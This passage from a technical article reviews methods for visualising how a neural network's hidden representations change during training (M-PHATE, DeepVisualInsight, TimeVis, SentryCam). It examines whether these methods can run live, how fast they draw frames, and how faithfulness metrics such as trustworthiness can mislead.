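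Zhou and colleagues compare a well-trained network with an overfitted one. In the fourth block, close to the output, the well-trained network forms one clear cluster per class, while the overfitted network splits some classes into several. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the overfitted network distinguishing too finely between images of the same class. Their interpretation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of networks, and a class can also split for good reasons, such as containing two different kinds of object.

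They use "real time" to describe how quickly the browser draws the display's points. The layouts come from a completed series of epochs. In 2022, running the tool alongside training was still a plan.

### M-PHATE draws neurons

In Multislice PHATE, or M-PHATE, each point is a hidden neuron at one epoch, rather than an input as in the methods so far. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) designed it to show how a network's neurons divide up their work during training.

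At every epoch, the program passes p inputs through the network and records a list of p activations for each neuron. It subtracts the neuron's average from each activation, because otherwise the picture would mostly reflect the neurons' biases. It then divides by the standard deviation to remove differences in the size of the responses, which matter little because the next layer can compensate with larger or smaller weights. After these two steps, two neurons have similar lists if they respond strongly to the same inputs, even if they belong to different layers.

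If T(τ, i) is the list for neuron i at epoch τ, the program joins neurons i and j within the same epoch by a link of strength

exp(−(‖T(τ, i) − T(τ, j)‖ / σ)^α).

The strength is close to 1 for neurons with nearly equal lists and falls towards zero as they become less alike. The width σ is the distance from neuron i to its k-th nearest neighbour in that epoch, so every neuron has some strong links, and α determines how sharply the strength falls. Between epochs, the program links a neuron only to itself:

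exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(υ, i)‖² / ε²),

where υ is another epoch and ε is one fixed width for the whole run. All other links are zero. A neuron that responds in the same way at epochs 200 and 210 therefore has a strong link to its own past, while one that has changed its role has a weak link.

The program then models a random walk along the links, in which stronger links are more likely to be followed. Each step goes from a neuron at one epoch to another neuron in that epoch or to the same neuron in another epoch. Two points count as similar if walks from them are likely to reach the same places after a certain number of steps. PHATE, the projection method M-PHATE is named after, compares the logarithms of the probabilities of reaching each place and arranges the points so that the distances between them on the page match the differences as closely as possible.

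In the main example, a network with three layers of 64 neurons learned to classify MNIST digits over 300 epochs and reached 96% accuracy on validation data. The picture contains one point for each neuron at each epoch, or 57,600 points. The table of links between them has 3.3 billion entries, but fewer than 1% can be nonzero. Neurons moved far between the early epochs and less and less as training settled. In later epochs, neurons that respond most to the same digit gathered together, often from different layers. Ordinary t-SNE, which ignores the order of the epochs, showed no meaningful development in the same data.

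Gigante and colleagues then asked whether the picture can distinguish a network that learns general rules from one that memorises. They trained eight networks with three layers of 128 neurons. One used no technique against overfitting, and five used different techniques, including dropout. The last two had nothing general to learn, because one was trained on MNIST images with random labels and the other on images made of random pixels. For each network, they measured how widely the points spread within each epoch and added up the results. They compared this total with the gap between training and validation loss after 300 epochs, which grows with memorisation.

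The more a network memorised, the smaller its spread tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The network with dropout memorised least and had a total spread of 382, while the one trained on random pixels memorised most and had a spread of 0.03. Gigante and colleagues explain that a network that memorises random labels relies on minute differences between images, so most of its neurons respond to very few images and look alike. The correlation was still −0.95 when they built the pictures from training data alone, so the method may reveal memorisation without validation data.

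The test includes only eight small networks, two of which could do nothing but memorise. It also compares complete runs. M-PHATE links all the epochs, so a picture drawn at epoch 50 would change once epoch 51 was added. A live view could calculate how similar the neurons' responses are within each epoch, without the links between epochs, but Gigante and colleagues did not test whether that simpler measure works as well.

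### DeepVisualInsight trains an autoencoder for each checkpoint

*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) again plots inputs, and adds a background that shows how the network would classify every position on the page. It trains a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint. The encoder, φ, turns a representation x into a position y on the page, and the decoder, ψ, turns a position back into a full representation. To colour a spot, the program decodes it, passes the result through the rest of the network and uses the colour of the winning class. Spots where the two highest scores are nearly equal are white, so with ten classes the picture looks like a map of ten territories with white borders.

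Yang and colleagues define four properties that such a series of maps should have. Nₖ(xᵢ) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i among the representations, Nₖ(yᵢ) is the set of its k nearest neighbours on the map, and N is the number of inputs.

The map should preserve neighbours. The share of neighbours that are the same in both places,

(1/N) Σᵢ |Nₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(yᵢ)| / k,

should be as high as possible.

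It should preserve closeness to the borders. For this, the program needs examples on the borders, which it makes by blending two images from different classes and adjusting the mixture until the network is undecided. If Bₖ denotes the k nearest of these border examples, the map should maximise

(1/N) Σᵢ |Bₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Bₖ(yᵢ)| / k.

It should be reversible, because the colours depend on the decoder. A representation that the program encodes and then decodes should come back nearly unchanged, so the map should minimise

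(1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − ψ(φ(xᵢ))‖².

Finally, successive maps should be consistent. Let

sᵢ = |Nₖ(xᵢᵗ) ∩ Nₖ(xᵢᵗ⁺¹)| / k

be the share of its neighbours that input i keeps between checkpoints t and t + 1. Inputs that keep their neighbours should hardly move on the page, so the correlation

corr(sᵢ, ‖yᵢᵗ⁺¹ − yᵢᵗ‖)

should be as strongly negative as possible. This standard is better suited to the purpose than the flat penalty in dynamic t-SNE, because it permits movement where the neighbourhoods have really changed. It also passes the test of the four images, since a rotation leaves every sᵢ at 1.

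To achieve consistency, each autoencoder starts from the weights of the previous one, Wₜ₋₁, and its training includes the penalty

s̄ × ‖Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁‖²,

where s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, adding this penalty improved the correlation for the training images from −0.29 to −0.63. UMAP that also carried its state forward from one epoch to the next reached −0.62, so on this count DeepVisualInsight is hardly ahead.

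Yang and colleagues illustrate the maps with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, and adversarial training teaches the network to classify such images correctly. Over three iterations, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 51.3% to 67.8% and then 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 90.3% and then 89.9%.

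The maps follow one test image of a cat and the ten adversarial examples nearest to it, all labelled as dogs. Over the iterations, the border shifts and the adversarial examples correctly move into dog territory. The cat gradually moves with them, and the network finally classifies it as a dog. The accuracy figures show that the network became more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. The maps also show which images it now gets wrong and what they were close to, so a developer could look for more training examples of cats like this one.

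In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. Correctly labelled images moved into the territories of their classes within a few epochs. The mislabelled ones stayed in the territory of their true class until the middle of training or later, when training forced the network to memorise some of the wrong labels. A picture of the finished network would not show this delay. During the run, a developer could inspect the images that lag behind and correct any wrong labels before the network memorises them.

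Each autoencoder needs only the current checkpoint and the previous autoencoder, so the method could be used during training if each autoencoder trains quickly enough to keep up. Yang and colleagues applied it to completed sequences of checkpoints.

### TimeVis builds one graph for the whole run

The same group's next method, TimeVis, which Yang, Lin and colleagues presented in *Temporality Spatialization* in 2022, replaces this step-by-step procedure with a single graph in which each node is one input at one checkpoint. Links join an input to its neighbours at the same checkpoint and to itself at nearby checkpoints. The graph resembles M-PHATE's, with inputs in place of neurons. It makes positions easier to compare across many epochs than in DeepVisualInsight, which matches each map only to the one before, so that small errors can add up over a long run. *Temporality Spatialization* reports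 that TimeVis tracks the movement of inputs across epochs more faithfully than DeepVisualInsight and takes less time.

The drawback is that building the graph requires every checkpoint. A program could build it from the checkpoints available so far, but each new checkpoint would change the graph, and the program would then have to redraw the earlier frames or leave them inconsistent with the new ones. SentryCam, a system designed for use during training, has to make frames comparable without access to later checkpoints.

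| Method | Each point is | What keeps frames comparable | Can it run live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed basis | An input | The same two directions throughout | Yes, with a basis from an earlier checkpoint |
| Procrustes alignment | An input | Rotation onto the previous frame | Yes |
| Starting from the last layout | An input | Initial positions | Yes |
| Dynamic t-SNE | An input | A penalty on all movement | No, except in a one-sided version |
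| Aligned-UMAP, as in NeuroMapper | An input | A constraint between neighbouring epochs | No, it fits all epochs together |
| M-PHATE | A neuron | Links from each neuron to itself | No, the links span the run |
| DeepVisualInsight | An input | Each autoencoder starts from the last | Yes, if training it is fast enough |
| TimeVis | An input | Links from each input to itself | No, the graph spans the run |

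### When smooth frames hide a sudden change

A method that reduces false movement between frames can also distort real movement. Dynamic t-SNE, for example, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance a point moves between frames. A jump of 10 units in one step adds 100 to the sum, while ten steps of 1 unit add only 10, so spreading a sudden jump over several frames often lowers the total it minimises. If a network learns to recognise 1s between epochs 13 and 14, as the classifier of Li and colleagues did, the frames may show the 1s drifting into place from epoch 9 to epoch 18. Anyone who used those frames to date the change, or to find out which data the network had just seen, would examine the wrong epochs. Li and colleagues found this change hard to notice in both dynamic t-SNE and the unaligned plots.

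Alignment can also distort the frame for the untrained network, which serves as the baseline. In *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad aligned frames from epochs 0, 5, 10 and 100 of two digit classifiers, and the classes were already well separated at epoch 0. Some of this separation is real, since the untrained digit network described at the beginning also formed clusters in a plot that no later frame had influenced. But Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that their method forces the first frame to resemble the later, better separated ones. They saw much the same result with very small values of λ, but in their formula λ weights fidelity to the data and 1 − λ weights alignment, so a small λ makes the alignment stronger. Their check therefore doesn't show how much of the separation was real.

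Researchers' expectations can also favour methods that show smooth change. Vernier and colleagues drew the training of a CIFAR-10 network with 13 methods, joining each image's positions over 30 epochs into a trail. They expected the trails to start close together and fan out smoothly into ten clusters, partly because Rauber and colleagues had seen such a pattern in their digit network. Four methods produced it, including both of their own, and they counted this in those methods' favour. A method that faithfully showed abrupt changes in a network's representations would do badly by that standard.

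Methods that relax the constraint when the data change are less likely to hide an event. In M-PHATE, a neuron that suddenly takes on a new role has only a weak link to its past. Gigante and colleagues trained networks on five pairs of digits in turn, and the pictures of networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, show the structure collapsing abruptly when the task changes. DeepVisualInsight also relaxes its penalty when inputs lose their neighbours, but it uses the average share of neighbours kept across all inputs. If the images in a small class, a tenth of the data, suddenly lose all their neighbours and the rest keep theirs, the average falls only from 1 to 0.9. The penalty stays almost as strong as before, even though this change may be exactly what the developer is watching for.

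PCA with a fixed basis and Procrustes alignment is the safest choice for a first live view. It may not separate groups that t-SNE would, but it can't spread a change over several epochs, because no frame depends on a later one and the alignment moves all points together. A developer who prefers a smoother method should also draw some frames without the smoothing constraint. For dynamic t-SNE, Rauber and colleagues recommend comparing λ = 0 with a low value before choosing.

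The developer can also calculate sᵢ directly from the representations. Suppose images usually keep about 90% of their neighbours from one checkpoint to the next, but scans from one hospital suddenly keep only 40%. The network has then reorganised those scans, even if their points barely move between pictures. If the points move a lot but every class keeps its usual share of neighbours, the cause is probably the projection.

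## Drawing fast enough to keep up with training

A live view keeps up with training if drawing a frame takes less time than the interval between recordings. This is rarely difficult on long runs. If a team records activations every hour, a frame that takes ten minutes to draw is fast enough. Views fall behind on short runs with quick epochs, or when a frame contains very many points.

### How SentryCam draws a frame

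Yang and Dong built SentryCam specifically for use during training. They required it to be live, automatic so that nobody prepares frames by hand, and extensible so that it can include inputs that arrive after the run has begun. SentryCam uses only a few past checkpoints, whereas TimeVis needs every checkpoint of the run.

When a new checkpoint arrives, the program builds a graph of nearest neighbours among the current representations, as UMAP does. The link from input i to its neighbour j has the strength

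v(j|i) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where d is the distance between the two representations, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a width that adapts to how crowded the surroundings are. The nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1. Since i may be close to j by this standard when j is not close to i, UMAP merges the two directions into one strength:

vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) × v(i|j).

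The program then links the current representations to those from earlier epochs at distances of 2, 4, 8 and so on. At epoch 100 it uses epochs 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36. Because the distances double, the number of past epochs it uses grows slowly, from six at epoch 100 to seven at epoch 200. The program must still keep the representations of up to 128 past epochs, because it needs each one again later. For 50,000 images with 512 numbers each, that is about 13 gigabytes.

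The links to the past depend on cosine similarity, which is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores length, so a representation that doubles in length without changing direction counts as unchanged, but rotation changes it. When the rectangle of four images in the earlier example turned by 90 degrees, the similarity between each image's old and new representation was 0, although every image kept the same neighbours.

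All the distances are also even numbers, so no link joins an even epoch to an odd one. Successive frames may therefore not line up when every epoch is drawn, and it is worth checking that they do.

An autoencoder then learns to place the points. Its encoder turns each representation into a position y on the page, and the closeness of two positions is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ),

where a and b are constants. Training makes the closeness on the page match the strength of the links by minimising the UMAP loss,

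Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))].

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. As in DeepVisualInsight, a reconstruction loss keeps the picture reversible, so it can show how the network would classify each position.

The autoencoder contains normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through it. This helps because the size of the representations can change a great deal during a run. SentryCam also searches for how much of the data it can drop before fitting the autoencoder, since the time for each pass through the data is roughly proportional to the number of points.

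### The queue missing from the timings

Yang and Dong timed SentryCam on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and FOOD101 (photographs of 101 dishes). On each dataset, they trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which applies the design of language models to patches of an image. The CIFAR runs lasted 200 epochs. The FOOD101 runs started from networks already trained on other images and lasted 20 epochs.

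The convolutional network takes 10.6 seconds to complete an epoch of CIFAR-10, and SentryCam takes 65.7 seconds to draw a frame. Yang and Dong also give 65.7 seconds as the average delay. This is correct only if a free worker (a process with its own processor) is available whenever a checkpoint appears. If one worker draws every epoch in order, checkpoints arrive about six times faster than it can deal with them. With drawing time D and epoch time T, the delay of frame n is

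D + (n − 1) × (D − T),

as long as D is greater than T. For the last of 200 frames this gives 65.7 + 199 × 55.1, or about 11,000 seconds. Training ends after 35 minutes, by which time the worker has finished 32 frames. The last frame appears three hours later, so most of the "live" view would be checkpoint replay.

| Network and data | Epoch | Frame | Delay of the last frame with one worker | Workers needed to draw every epoch |
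|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10.6 s | 65.7 s | 11,031 s | 7 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 16.0 s | 61.3 s | 9,076 s | 4 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 27.8 s | 67.2 s | 7,908 s | 3 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 50.6 s | 66.1 s | 3,151 s | 2 |
| Convolutional, FOOD101 | 237.6 s | 234.6 s | About 235 s | 1 |
| Transformer, FOOD101 | 683.2 s | 484.1 s | About 484 s | 1 |

On FOOD101, SentryCam keeps up with training. The margin for the convolutional network is only three seconds, and the slowest frame took 245.3 seconds, longer than an epoch, but the worker can catch up from an occasional slow frame during the faster ones. Even if every frame took 245 seconds, the view would be only about 150 seconds further behind after 20 epochs.

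Yang and Dong report far longer delays for the older methods, but those delays rest on different assumptions. On CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network, they give DeepVisualInsight an average delay of 12,374 seconds, which makes SentryCam look 188 times faster. However, DeepVisualInsight takes 112.6 seconds to draw each frame. Suppose drawing starts only when training ends, after 2,120 seconds, and one worker then draws the 200 frames in order. Frame n appears after 2,120 + 112.6n seconds. Its checkpoint is ready after 10.6n seconds, so its delay is 2,120 + 102n seconds. This gives delays of 2,222 seconds for the first frame, 22,520 for the last and 12,371 on average, close to the reported 2,237, 22,522 and 12,374.

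Waiting for training to end makes up only about 1,055 seconds of that average. Almost all the rest is queueing time, which SentryCam's figure excludes. With no queue for either method, the delay would be 65.7 seconds for SentryCam and 112.6 for the other method. If each method had one worker that started drawing during training, the average delays would be about 5,550 and 10,260 seconds. In both cases, SentryCam would be less than twice as fast.

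The assumptions also change from one dataset to another. On FOOD101, DeepVisualInsight's average delay for the convolutional network is 5,171 seconds, which equals the 4,752-second training run plus 419 seconds for one frame. Waiting for training to end makes up 92% of this delay, and none of it is time spent in a queue. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, TimeVis has a reported delay of 7,254 seconds, although training alone took about 10,120. The reported delay can't include the full wait from an early checkpoint to the end of the run, and probably covers only the time needed to fit the picture.

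Time per frame is a fairer comparison, and by that measure SentryCam was 1.4 to 1.9 times faster than DeepVisualInsight in all six cases. This speedup is useful, but the larger change is that SentryCam starts drawing before training ends, although DeepVisualInsight could also do this.

Both methods take a lot of computing for small networks. Drawing all 200 CIFAR-10 frames with SentryCam takes 13,140 seconds (65.7 seconds each), six times as long as training the network. If training paused for each frame, a 35-minute run would last more than four hours. Drawing takes a much smaller share of the time for large models, because drawing time depends on the number of points and the length of each representation, not directly on the number of weights. If recordings were an hour apart, 65.7 seconds of drawing would be under 2% of that interval.

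### Skipping epochs or adding workers

The simplest remedy is to skip epochs. Whenever the worker becomes free, it takes the newest checkpoint and skips any older ones still waiting. In the CIFAR-10 run, this gives a new frame about every six epochs. Each frame is 66 to 76 seconds old when it appears and stays on screen until the next is ready, so the display is never more than about 142 seconds, or 13 epochs, out of date, down from three hours.

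The program can store the probe set's activations at every epoch, even if it draws only some of them, and fill in the missing frames later. If something changes between the frames for epochs 42 and 49, the developer can request epochs 43 to 48 before the worker continues with new ones. Frames drawn at a fixed interval, such as every seventh epoch, are easier to read than frames drawn at irregular intervals, because each step between frames represents the same amount of training.

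Adding workers allows every epoch to be drawn but does not shorten the delay. Seven workers could each take every seventh checkpoint of the CIFAR-10 run, and each frame would still appear about 66 seconds late. This works only if a worker can start a frame before the previous one is finished. DeepVisualInsight starts each autoencoder from the weights of the last, so additional workers would sit idle.

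Several GPUs can also share the work on a single frame, which does reduce the delay. NVIDIA's *Run Massive-Scale UMAP in Minutes Using Multiple GPUs* explains how its cuML library divides the search for neighbours, usually the slowest part for very large datasets. The program sorts the points into clusters and assigns each point to the two or more clusters closest to it, so that it can still find neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary. Each GPU finds the neighbours within its own clusters, and the program merges the results. Eight H100s took eight minutes to process 106 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or about 870 gigabytes of data.

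NVIDIA says this is up to 74 times faster than an ordinary processor, but the comparison figure is projected from smaller samples because the full job ran out of memory on a machine with 2 terabytes. *Massive-Scale Out-Of-Core UMAP on the GPU* (Park, Nolet and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying method as a way to make analysis interactive at sizes where ordinary processors often take hours or days. A developer might want a picture of this size to look at every token in a large collection of text, but would be unlikely to want one at every checkpoint.

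### Drawing fewer points

Many live views are already fast enough, because a small probe set is quick to draw. In *FastUMAP*, Li (2026) timed several projection methods on one workstation, using each method's standard software. Data with more than 50 dimensions were first reduced to at most 50 with PCA, and the timings exclude that step.

| Points | FastUMAP | UMAP | openTSNE | Barnes–Hut t-SNE |
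|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.13 s | 2.6 s | 2.4 s | 2.2 s |
| 13,611 | 0.84 s | 3.3 s | 18.8 s | 102.9 s |
| 70,000 (MNIST) | 4.7 s | 19.4 s | 49.5 s | 75.1 s |

Barnes–Hut t-SNE ran on a single core while the others used several, so the table compares the methods' default running times rather than their speed under equal conditions. Barnes–Hut t-SNE also took longer on 13,611 points than on 70,000, so running time depends on more than the number of points.

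Every method in the table finishes within three seconds at 2,000 points, the size of the probe set in the first example. Even the fastest run that Yang and Dong timed takes 10.6 seconds per epoch. A developer can therefore draw a plain UMAP or t-SNE plot after every epoch on an ordinary processor and still have time to align it with the previous frame. SentryCam takes longer to draw, but it also links the picture to earlier epochs, includes a decoder and can place new inputs without fitting the picture again.

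A smaller sample may also change the picture less than one would expect. *UMAP* (2018) compares layouts of subsamples of a single-cell dataset with the layout of the full dataset, using the average Procrustes distance per point. Layouts of only 5% of the cells were very close to the full layout, closer than t-SNE layouts came even when t-SNE used all the cells. If the same holds for CIFAR-10, 2,500 of its 50,000 training images might be enough to show the main clusters. But the comparison covers only one dataset, and it doesn't show whether a group that makes up 1% of the data would still be visible.

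FastUMAP instead plots every point but simplifies the links between them. It picks a limited number of points as landmarks and links every point only to its nearest landmarks. It then works out a rough layout for the landmarks and places each remaining point at a weighted average of its landmarks' positions. Finally, it improves all the positions with UMAP's usual pulling and pushing. For the 70,000 MNIST images, it used at most 5,000 landmarks, or about 7% of the points.

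FastUMAP gives up some accuracy for speed. Li classified each point by its five nearest neighbours in the plot, a test similar to the neighbourhood hit. FastUMAP scored 90.3% on MNIST, against 97.4% for UMAP. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 74.7%, against 75.9% for UMAP and 84.1% for Barnes–Hut t-SNE. A viewer could therefore blame the network for a mixture of classes that the shortcut caused. The direct remedy is to use more landmarks. If all points are landmarks and the settings match, FastUMAP becomes ordinary UMAP.

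The training job can also reduce the data before sending them to the drawing program. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Situ Visual Analytics Framework for Deep Neural Networks*, extract features from the training data where they arise and use only those features for real-time views. They argue that complete records of a network's activity are usually too large to store, and that writing them slows training. This argument does not apply to the activations of a small probe set.

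### UMAP and t-SNE on a GPU

A GPU becomes useful when a frame contains tens of thousands of points or more. An exact search for neighbours compares every pair of points, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. Searching 50,000 images therefore takes about 625 times as many comparisons as searching 2,000. GPUs suit this work because they can calculate many distances at once.

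In *Bringing UMAP Closer to the Speed of Light with GPU Acceleration*, Nolet, Lafargue and colleagues (2020) rewrote UMAP for GPUs and made it up to 100 times faster. They found that for a few hundred thousand points with a few hundred numbers each, the exact search for neighbours took 26% of the computing time, and only arranging the points on the page took longer. For larger datasets, the search became the slowest part.

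Their software accepts a neighbour graph that another program has computed. In a live view, this saves time when the developer wants to draw the same checkpoint with several settings. The developer can also use the lists of neighbours to calculate what share of its neighbours each input has kept since the last checkpoint. Each checkpoint needs a new graph, however, because the representations change during training.

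NVIDIA has more recently reported that the same library runs UMAP an average of 60 times faster on an H100 than on a server processor. According to the documentation from RAPIDS, the project that cuML belongs to, data with many features gain more speed than data with few, and t-SNE and UMAP are among the methods that gain the most. Hidden representations usually have hundreds or thousands of features, so they are among the data that gain more. Dividing the 19.4 seconds for MNIST by 60 would not give a reliable estimate, because that time comes from a different machine and preparation takes up a larger share of the time in small jobs.

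t-SNE is also no longer impossibly slow for large datasets. The original method calculates the forces between all pairs of points, so its running time grows with the square of the number of points. Kolpakov and Rivin (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation*, point out that modern versions use fast approximations instead, and that current software for large datasets no longer takes quadratic time.

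Their timings include compiling the program, moving the data to the GPU, finding the neighbours and arranging the points. A team choosing a method for a live view should do the same. Compilation can make the first frame much slower than the rest, so timing a single frame is a poor way to predict the speed of the whole run. Loading the checkpoint, passing the probe set through the network and sending the picture to the browser also add to the delay, but benchmarks of projection software rarely include them.

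### Showing a picture before it is finished

Progressive projection shows a rough picture early and improves it while the viewer watches. *GPUMAP* (Jung and Jo, 2026) drew 5 million points from a physics dataset on a single GPU in a desktop computer. The first picture appeared after 8.4 seconds, and improved versions followed at 19.9 and 27.0 seconds. Standard GPU software for UMAP showed nothing until it finished, after 50.4 seconds.

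GPUMAP divides UMAP into small operations and alternates between them. An insertion adds a point, finds approximate neighbours among the points already present, and places the new point near them. An update improves the lists of neighbours by checking whether the neighbours of a point's neighbours are closer than those on its list. An embedding operation moves points in the plot. The user can set a time limit for each round, such as ten seconds. The program estimates from the last five rounds how many operations will fit, runs them, and shows the new plot. In tests, the rounds stayed close to their limits.

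Producing early pictures takes extra computing. With the schedule Jung and Jo recommend, which spends half of each round on updates, the complete layout took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as GPUMAP took without intermediate pictures. They also scored each picture by how well each point's neighbours matched those in ordinary UMAP layouts, with a fresh UMAP layout scoring 1. When the version without intermediate pictures finished, the progressive version still scored about 0.3 lower on average, but it usually caught up by the end and was sometimes better.

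Someone watching training live could mistake the gradual improvement of a progressive picture for learning, as can happen with layouts carried forward from the previous frame. In one test, Jung and Jo added ten separate balls of points one after another, and the arrival of a new ball temporarily split an older one in two. Someone watching a network might take such a split for a class dividing into subgroups. Adding the points in random order makes this mistake less likely, and comparing only the finished layouts of two checkpoints avoids most of the problem.

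Drawing pictures more often can also make their quality less consistent. On one of two datasets, quality varied more with a limit of five seconds per round than with a limit of ten.

Progressive projection suits a developer who has stopped at one checkpoint to look at a million tokens. It adds little when a frame has 2,000 points and appears in three seconds, and it can't help a view that has already fallen behind training, because it increases the total computation.

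### Reusing a fixed projection

Frames are fastest to draw when the projection needs no fitting. Projecting 2,000 representations of 1,000 numbers each onto two fixed PCA axes takes 4 million multiplications, which any modern processor completes in a few milliseconds. Even 50,000 representations of 512 numbers need only about 51 million, so the projection can keep up with training.

A fixed neural network can also serve as the projection. The developer trains an encoder on the representations from one checkpoint and then uses it for later ones. Each frame requires only a forward pass through the encoder, which preserves UMAP's curved, well-separated clusters with a small fraction of the computation. But as Jung and Jo note about such methods, the encoder must be trained before the first picture can appear, and the mapping does not adapt to new data afterward. If the network forms a new group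 at epoch 60, an encoder trained at epoch 20 may place it on top of an old one.

The reconstruction loss can help detect this. If the encoder has a matching decoder, the program can encode and decode the current representations and measure how much they change. If the error, as a share of the representations' total spread, has risen from 5% at epoch 20 to 15% by epoch 60, the picture leaves out much more than before, and it is time to fit a new encoder.

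Even a forward pass takes time if the dataset is large. glass-box-umap's guide *Monitoring training* describes a live plot of this sort, although the network being trained there is the one that computes the projection. After every epoch, the program sends new positions to a web page, where the user can go back through the run with a slider. According to the guide, projecting a large dataset after every epoch noticeably slows training, and it is better to pass in a representative subsample.

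A fast projection and a slow one can use the same recordings. In the CIFAR-10 run, projecting onto a fixed basis could produce a frame after every epoch, and one SentryCam worker could add a detailed frame every seventh epoch. The 28 detailed frames would take about 1,840 seconds, a little less than the run. If the points in the fast view suddenly move, the developer can send that checkpoint to the front of the worker's queue and get its detailed frame in about two minutes.

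## Checking that the picture is faithful and correctly read

A frame can put the wrong inputs next to each other even if it appears on time and lines up with the previous frame. Numerical tests catch many such errors, but a picture can do well on one test and badly on another. Even an accurate picture can mislead people who read too much into it.

### Four tests of a picture

The simplest test is neighbour preservation, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that are the same in the picture and in the full representation. DeepVisualInsight also used this test. A false neighbour in the picture lowers the score by the same amount whether it narrowly misses being a true neighbour or is far away in the full representation.

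Trustworthiness takes the size of the error into account. The definition in scikit-learn's *trustworthiness*, the reference page for a function in a popular Python library, is

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, r(i, j) − k).

Here n is the number of inputs, and j runs over the k nearest neighbours of input i on the page. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the closest input to i in the full representation, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on. A true neighbour adds nothing to the sum, and a false one adds more the further it is from i in the full representation. *Neural Surveillance* (Yang and Dong, 2024), which introduced SentryCam, misprints the formula with the sums in the denominator, so developers should not copy it from there.

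Suppose that six images have representations of two numbers each:

A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (5, 0), D = (9, 0), E = (14, 0), F = (2.5, 20).

The projection simply drops the second number. F, which is far from all the others, then lands between B and C. With k = 1, the calculation is as follows:

| Image | True nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour on the page | True rank of that neighbour | Penalty |
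|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | F | 5 | 4 |
| C | B | F | 5 | 4 |
| D | C | C | 1 | 0 |
| E | D | D | 1 | 0 |
| F | B | B | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six images keep their nearest neighbour, so neighbour preservation is 67%. The penalties add up to 8 and the factor in front of the sum is 2/48, so trustworthiness is 1 − (2/48) × 8, or 0.67. The two scores agree only because F is the worst possible neighbour for both B and C. If B and C had each landed next to their second-nearest image, neighbour preservation would still be 67%, but trustworthiness would be 0.92.

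*Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction*, a 2024 paper on projection methods, pairs this measure with continuity, which penalises true neighbours that end up apart in the projection. In the example, A is no longer B's nearest neighbour and B is no longer C's, but each is still the second nearest, so continuity is 0.92. The projection has mostly added false neighbours and hardly separated true ones.

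Trustworthiness scores tend to make a picture seem more faithful than it is. At k = 15, a random arrangement of 2,000 points scores about 0.5, although its neighbour preservation is below 1%. Even at a score of 0.95, for the same k and number of points, a point's neighbours on the page are on average 99 places outside its true top 15.

Reconstruction accuracy applies only to methods with an encoder φ and a decoder ψ, such as DeepVisualInsight and SentryCam. If g(x) is the class that the rest of the network predicts from a representation x, it is the share of inputs for which

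g(ψ(φ(xᵢ))) = g(xᵢ).

A low score means the coloured background is wrong even at the positions of the inputs. But an autoencoder that drew every image of a class at the same spot could score 100% while hiding all the structure inside the class, such as a separate group of scans from one hospital. The score also doesn't test the background between the inputs, where viewers look for borders.

Temporal rank correlation tests movement. For one input at one checkpoint, the program ranks the other checkpoints by how far away the input's representation was at each of them. It ranks them again by distance on the page and compares the two lists with Spearman's formula,

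ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of other checkpoints and d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks. Suppose that, seen from epoch 1, epochs 2 to 5 rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in the full representation and 1, 2, 4, 3 on the page. Then ρ = 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

This test compares each input's representation only with that input's representations earlier and later in training. It also counts a rotation of the whole representation as movement, so it can penalise a picture for an alignment step that correctly removed the rotation.

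### A high score for a single streak

Yang and Dong used all four tests to compare SentryCam with DeepVisualInsight and TimeVis at early, middle and late stages of training. SentryCam matched or beat both on neighbour preservation, trustworthiness and reconstruction accuracy. TimeVis failed outright at reconstruction with the convolutional network on FOOD101, as did DeepVisualInsight with the transformer on CIFAR-100. On temporal rank correlation, SentryCam came close to TimeVis, which uses every checkpoint, and both generally scored well above DeepVisualInsight.

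The exception was ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on FOOD101. DeepVisualInsight had a higher temporal rank correlation than SentryCam on this network, yet its picture at epoch 20 shows the photographs of 101 dishes as one long streak. The network reached 67% accuracy, compared with about 1% for guessing, so its representations must distinguish many of the dishes. The correlation can still be high because points can move along a streak in the right order while the classes overlap.

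Yang and Dong ran the older methods with the settings from the papers that introduced them, so some of the failures might disappear with tuning. Still, it is reasonable to expect a monitoring tool to work without tuning for every new dataset, because it has to be usable from the first epoch. In either case, temporal correlation alone is not enough to judge a series of frames. Neighbour preservation within each frame tests something different and is quick to compute.

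### What t-SNE and UMAP don't show

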